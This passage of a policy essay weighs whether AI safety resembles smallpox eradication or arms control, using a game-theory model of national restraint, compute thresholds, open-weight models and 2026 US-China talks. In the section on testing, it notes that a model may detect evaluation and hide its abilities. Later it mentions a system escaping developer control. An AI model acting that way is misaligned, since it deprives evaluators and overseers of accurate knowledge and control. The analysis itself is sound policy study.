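Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, Oxford, Tsinghua University in Beijing and other institutions published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in March 2025. The paper also divides AI safety into parts, treating research breakthroughs as a single-best-effort good and the writing of common standards as an aggregate effort. It classes basic safeguards and monitoring as a weakest-link good, since unsafe development in any country could endanger the rest.

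Both analyses divide AI safety into several goods. They agree that one capable contributor could supply the technical breakthroughs, and that rivalry could keep even otherwise easy tasks from getting done. AI Impacts includes no weakest-link task, probably because it was considering a few governments close to superintelligence. Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between competing states but have no separate category for mutual restraint.

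They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good may weaken the responsibility of the few companies and states that create most of the danger. This problem did not arise with smallpox, because the disease survived longest in countries that needed help, whereas the most advanced AI comes from countries that don't.

### Research, safeguards and limits

Combining the two schemes gives three main tasks: sharing safety research, getting every developer of dangerous models to use safeguards, and limiting the development of the most capable systems.

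Sharing research is the easiest condition to meet for AI risks. In the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that agreeing on priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often does competitors little or no harm. They make an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Blomquist and colleagues are more cautious, because some safety research also makes models more capable. They think countries can safely share testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms. Research on making models more reliable, or on making them do what their developers intend, is harder to separate from work on capabilities.

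That second group includes the most important unsolved problem, which is ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November 2026 that there were "no known methods" for doing this. The research that rivals need most may therefore be harder for them to share than some other research.

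Safeguards protect people only where developers use them. If a criminal can choose between models, the least protected one that is capable enough decides the outcome, which makes this a weakest-link task. Suppose ten developers each have a 95 percent chance of keeping effective safeguards in place. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent

Accidents are different, because each developer adds to the total risk, as each high-containment laboratory does.

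### When would rivals hold back?

Limiting development is the hardest task because a country may gain by ignoring the limits. Suppose two countries can each develop a dangerous system or hold back. A country that goes ahead alone gains an advantage worth B, and the country left behind loses L. Each project also carries a risk of disaster, with an expected loss of R for each country. If both hold back, neither gains or loses, but if both go ahead, their advantages cancel out and each loses 2R.

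A country whose rival holds back should do the same if R is greater than B. If the rival goes ahead, it should still hold back only if R is greater than L. With B = 10 and L = 20, the outcome depends on how dangerous each project is:

| R | Each country's best choice | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go ahead whatever the rival does; both lose 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 | Do the same as the rival | Coordination game |
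| 25 | Hold back whatever the rival does | No agreement needed |

In the coordination game, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least

Q = (L − R) / (L − B)

The required chance is 80 percent when R is 12, 50 percent when R is 15, and 20 percent when R is 18. Both the danger of the technology and the quality of inspections therefore affect whether an agreement can hold.

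Smallpox had no equivalent of B, since no country gained an advantage over its rivals by letting the disease spread at home. With AI, governments must weigh a disputed risk against a benefit they expect to be large. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the model, that means a very high L. A government that believes this will hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival is holding back too, or if it thinks the danger is also very high.

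### The seven conditions applied

| Condition | Sharing safety research | Safeguards at every developer | Limits on frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each state gains | Mostly | Partly: developers bear the cost | Only if the danger outweighs the advantage |
| 2. Cheap tool works everywhere | Partly: some problems are unsolved | Partly: users can remove safeguards from open models | Partly: stopping is simple, checking is not |
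| 3. Outside money and skill | Some | Little so far | Not the main obstacle |
| 4. Success is visible | Yes, once published | Partly: tests cannot prove safety | Partly: data centres are visible, their work is not |
| 5. Rivals accept a common body | Partly | Not yet | No |
| 6. All territory within reach | Not required | Not secret projects | Not secret projects |
| 7. Finite task, lasting result | Partly: findings last, but models change | No | No |

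The second condition is closer to being met for present AI dangers than for future ones. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This resembles smallpox in 1958, when a good vaccine existed but many countries could not use it properly. The heads of the AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current techniques will be enough for more capable systems. If no adequate remedy exists, money and organisation will not be enough, as the malaria campaign in tropical Africa showed.

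Success is also harder to see with AI. A child's scars showed that smallpox had been in a village, whereas a company can train a model without outsiders noticing. The best substitute for such visible evidence is computing power, because developers need a lot of it and only a few companies make the chips. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most proposed treaties would regulate any model whose training used more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

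A threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations to develop would take only 2.8 × 10^23 two years later. Inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly and watch many more computers each time. They might count the chips in a data centre, but they would also need to know whether those chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers.

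Testing the finished model helps only partly. Scholefield and colleagues discuss Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless in practice. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. But a failed test is now less reassuring, because a model, unlike the smallpox virus, may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. Bengio and colleagues call for tests that still work in such cases.

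The third condition changes because the countries and companies that matter most do not lack skill. India in 1973 wanted to end smallpox and accepted help to do it. A leading AI company, by contrast, gains customers by going ahead. Bengio and colleagues report that revenue from the most advanced models rose more than 400 percent in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the output of one of the world's thirty largest economies. That is more than $400 billion, about 200 times the total cost of smallpox eradication in today's money. No fund could compensate the AI industry for stopping in the way that donors could pay a reluctant country to finish vaccinating.

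### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Scientists value this freedom, as do companies that want to adapt a model to their own needs. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

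The gap between the leading companies' models and open-weight models limits how long the companies' safeguards can protect everyone. Suppose one company develops a model able to help with a biological attack and keeps it behind strong safeguards. Anyone could have a comparable model within a year if open-weight developers do nothing to prevent it.

No later agreement could recall that model. Nearly all the laboratories with smallpox virus eventually destroyed their samples or handed them over, but a published model may have thousands of copies on private computers, and deleting one leaves the others. Countries that missed a vaccination target could also try again the following year, but they cannot undo a dangerous release they have permitted.

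Agreements therefore have to apply before a model is released. Bengio and colleagues recommend removing dangerous material from a model's training data and, as a test before release, retraining the model for harmful purposes. They consider careful selection of training data the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. Because some releases will still go wrong, they also want research on how society can withstand misuse.

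A ban on open models would also be difficult. Many poorer countries depend on models that others have built, and Blomquist and colleagues expect them to object to safety rules that slow their access to the technology. Unlike the smallpox programme, which offered poor countries something they needed, a ban would require them to give up open models because of risks that mostly originate elsewhere.

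### Help, a neutral body and payment

Some parts of the smallpox programme could recur for AI, most clearly technical help for governments that have nobody able to test an advanced model. Scholefield and colleagues listed government AI safety institutes, or similar bodies, in only Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada in early 2025. Experts from those institutes could train people in other countries, as the CDC trained smallpox staff, and most governments would have no reason to refuse.

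Existing international funding for AI safety is small. In November 2024 ten members, including Kenya, formed an international network of AI safety institutes and announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated content. In today's money, international aid for smallpox eradication was more than 60 times that amount. In July 2025 Britain's institute opened a £15 million research fund with partners that included the Canadian government and several companies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a much larger fund of $3 billion, but it would pay for computing power, data and skills in developing countries, and safety would be only part of that.

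In 1967 the countries that needed help fighting smallpox were also the ones where it was spreading. By contrast, a country without AI experts is unlikely to build the most dangerous models, though it may host data centres, or its hospitals and power stations may be attacked. Training its officials would improve its detection and resilience but do little to restrain developers in California or Hangzhou.

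WHO also gave the superpowers a place to work together without either appearing to follow the other. Several countries or organizations could play this role for AI. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University, which suggests that Singapore can bring the American and Chinese sides together, at least for research. Blomquist and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that could pass on safety methods without revealing sensitive details. They also see a role for countries with advanced AI that are outside the main rivalries, but the most capable countries are rivals.

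In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel, which comes closer to a universal body. The United States opposed the experts' appointment in February 2026. WHO placed staff and equipment inside national smallpox programmes, but neither the panel nor the Singapore meetings have a budget to do the same.

Governments could also offer access to chips or models in return for safeguards. In 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, under an agreement that included security commitments to the US and UAE governments. G42 also moved away from Chinese equipment. The deal shows that offering access can secure commitments, but it also strengthened the US side of the rivalry with China.

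Offering access would probably win fewer concessions from China. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were placing few orders for the H200, the most advanced American chip they could buy under licence, because China was building its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The older model for such bargains is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The treaty has worked much better with states that wanted reactors than with states determined to have nuclear weapons.

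### The diplomacy of 2026

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought his meeting with President Xi Jinping had moved AI into a more practical dialogue between the two countries, and they called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

A three-day summit in Washington in September produced the first specific arrangements. The United States and China established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Their statements were almost the same, except that the American one used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and the Chinese one kept "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could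 help keep disputes from escalating.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that by 17 November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A smallpox report had an obvious trigger, a patient with a particular rash, and set off a known response.

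Before the next summit, held in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected competition to continue. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

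At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

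Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

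Incident reporting and independent checks resemble parts of the smallpox programme, and neither would require a country to fall behind a rival. Keeping humans in control is a more demanding commitment, because it could eventually mean holding back systems that nobody can control. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Britain may find it harder than WHO did to appear neutral, because it is an American ally and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

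### Is this 1958 or 1965?

Like the World Health Assembly's vote of 1958, the agreements of 2026 oblige governments to do very little. But talks between the major powers are further along. The United States showed little interest in the Soviet proposal of 1958, whereas the American and Chinese leaders have now discussed AI at three meetings in one year.

In 1965, Johnson's support for eradication soon led to a large American programme in Africa. The AI talks have led to nothing comparable, and Trump's warning about regulation makes a programme to limit development less likely than one for testing or incident reports. Even comparing the talks to 1958 overstates their progress, because Zhdanov could propose a known vaccine and point to countries where it had worked.

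The direct telegraph link that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a closer precedent for the incident channel. It was meant to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a war, and it did not limit any weapons. Bessent has described the AI dialogue in similar terms. Less than two months after that agreement, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles took another nine years.

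### Smallpox or arms control?

People who compare AI with smallpox stress that the superpowers cooperated while preparing to destroy each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to cooperate on AI too, because research on managing its risks is often in every competitor's interest and many of those risks are beyond any one country's or company's control. A criminal who uses AI to make a virus, or a system that escapes its developer's control, could harm both rivals.

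Those who prefer the comparison with arms control reply that the smallpox programme never required either superpower to give up something it valued. When ending the danger from smallpox did require restraint, the Soviet Union secretly kept developing the virus as a weapon. AI Impacts instead used the taboo on using nuclear weapons as its comparison. That taboo has held since 1945, even when a nuclear power was fighting a country without nuclear weapons. AI Impacts suggested that a similar taboo might develop around superintelligence, perhaps helped by a treaty, if every country able to build it understood the danger.

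The taboo is, however, an imperfect model for limiting AI development. It covers the use of weapons, which the whole world would notice, and it did not stop countries from building them. A limit on AI development would have to apply earlier, while the activity was still inside a data centre.

Arms control has succeeded where inspectors could count things. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors and failed to stop the Soviet programme. AI falls between these cases, because inspectors could count chips but training runs are easier to conceal. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes could pause development that it judged too risky. That would give an international body far more power than WHO had in the smallpox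 campaign, and states would have to consent to it first.

A harsher proposal relies on rivals to enforce the limits. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in 2025 that states would sabotage any project that threatened to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence, and that fear of sabotage would deter such projects. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress reliably enough to justify an attack, particularly when nobody can say which level of AI ability should trigger one.

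Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers such as terrorists' use of AI. He also wants the United States to keep up with its rivals and strengthen its own defences. His plan assumes that progress will be gradual and uneven, so that no single advance gives one country control over the other. If that assumption is wrong, the promise would matter most, and be least reliable, when one country was close to such an advance.

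Inspectors cannot enforce a limit until both sides agree on how to test a model and what counts as a serious incident, and governments can do this preparatory work without accepting any restraint. This gives supporters of the smallpox comparison a good answer to the charge that they avoid the harder problem of restraint. The arms control side replies that governments could agree on every test and still continue racing. Cooperation on smallpox did not slow the nuclear arms race, and exchanging information about AI failures could help both countries build more capable systems.

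Arms control is the better comparison for limits on frontier AI development, and smallpox eradication is the better one for research, testing and help to countries without experts. Shared tests could also affect whether governments accept limits, by changing what they believe about R, the danger in the model of restraint. If Washington and Beijing both trusted evidence that the danger exceeded the advantage of going ahead alone, they would be playing a coordination game, and each could hold back once it was sufficiently assured that the other would too. If the tests showed a smaller danger, or if either government distrusted them, the prisoner's dilemma would remain.
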